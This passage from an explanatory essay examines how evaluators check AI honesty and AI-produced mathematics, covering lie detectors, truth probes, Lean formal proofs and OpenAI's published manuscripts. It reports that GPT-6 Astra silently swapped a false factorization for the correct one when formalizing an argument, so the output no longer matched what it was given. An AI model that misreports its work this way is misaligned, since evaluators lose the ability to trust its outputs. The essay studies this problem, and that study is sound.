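To see what these results could mean in practice, suppose the suspicion scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, and evaluators accept false alarms on 5% of honest answers. The first detector would then catch about 36% of lies and the second about 51%. If ten answers in 1,000 were lies, the second would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about 50 honest answers.

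Some methods use the model's internal activity. A *truth probe* is a classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by this activity. *Honesty steering* shifts the activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers. Both did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

A better probe could still have the same problem as the reporter. Developers have to train it on statements whose truth they know, and for those statements, "this is true" and "people believe this" have the same answer. A probe that had learned to detect what people believe would look just as good as one that had learned to detect truth, until it was used on a statement that people were wrong about.

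### What a formal proof certifies

In mathematics, evaluators can sometimes confirm a claim without trusting the system that made it. People or AI systems can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a computer checks each step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement it proves follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code. Evaluators also have to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and does not use the command "sorry", which lets an author skip a step.

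People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If the code defines "prime" to include every odd number, the statement becomes trivial, because any even number is one plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the definition would notice the mistake.

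Lean also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement. The statement was that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0

for every *x* from −1 upwards. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. Asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result, but the written argument was still wrong.

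They also found mismatches in a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and published a paper and Lean code. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean results need five and so prove something weaker. In another, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

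Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous. People can still check a particular translation. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that makes it easier to compare the named definitions and steps of a formal proof with those of a detailed written one, though even a close match can't establish that the two correspond.

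Formal proof can still save evaluators a lot of work. The Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from it. They can confirm the result by checking the formal statement and its definitions, without following the whole argument. But this only works for claims that people can state formally, so a Lean proof can't show that two drugs are safe together or that a diamond is still in a vault.

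### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

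OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited its own internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's November report says outside experts found it.

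The main check on results without a Lean proof is still for specialists to read them. OpenAI says it will add more formal proofs, publish corrections while keeping the earlier versions public, and pay for workshops on the results. It consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group does not regard its involvement as validating the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

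Reading the manuscripts is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a colleague of hers who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Someone who can't follow the paper may not be able to tell whether this criticism is right either.

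Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how far to trust the successes. Suppose the model solved 330 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a faulty proof for each of the others. If OpenAI's checks accepted all the correct proofs and only 1% of the faulty ones, about 37 faulty proofs would be published, or 10% of the published results.

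Outsiders can't even start checking one later result. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other experts can only take the claim on trust or set it aside, and checking the proof would still take them an enormous amount of work once they had it.
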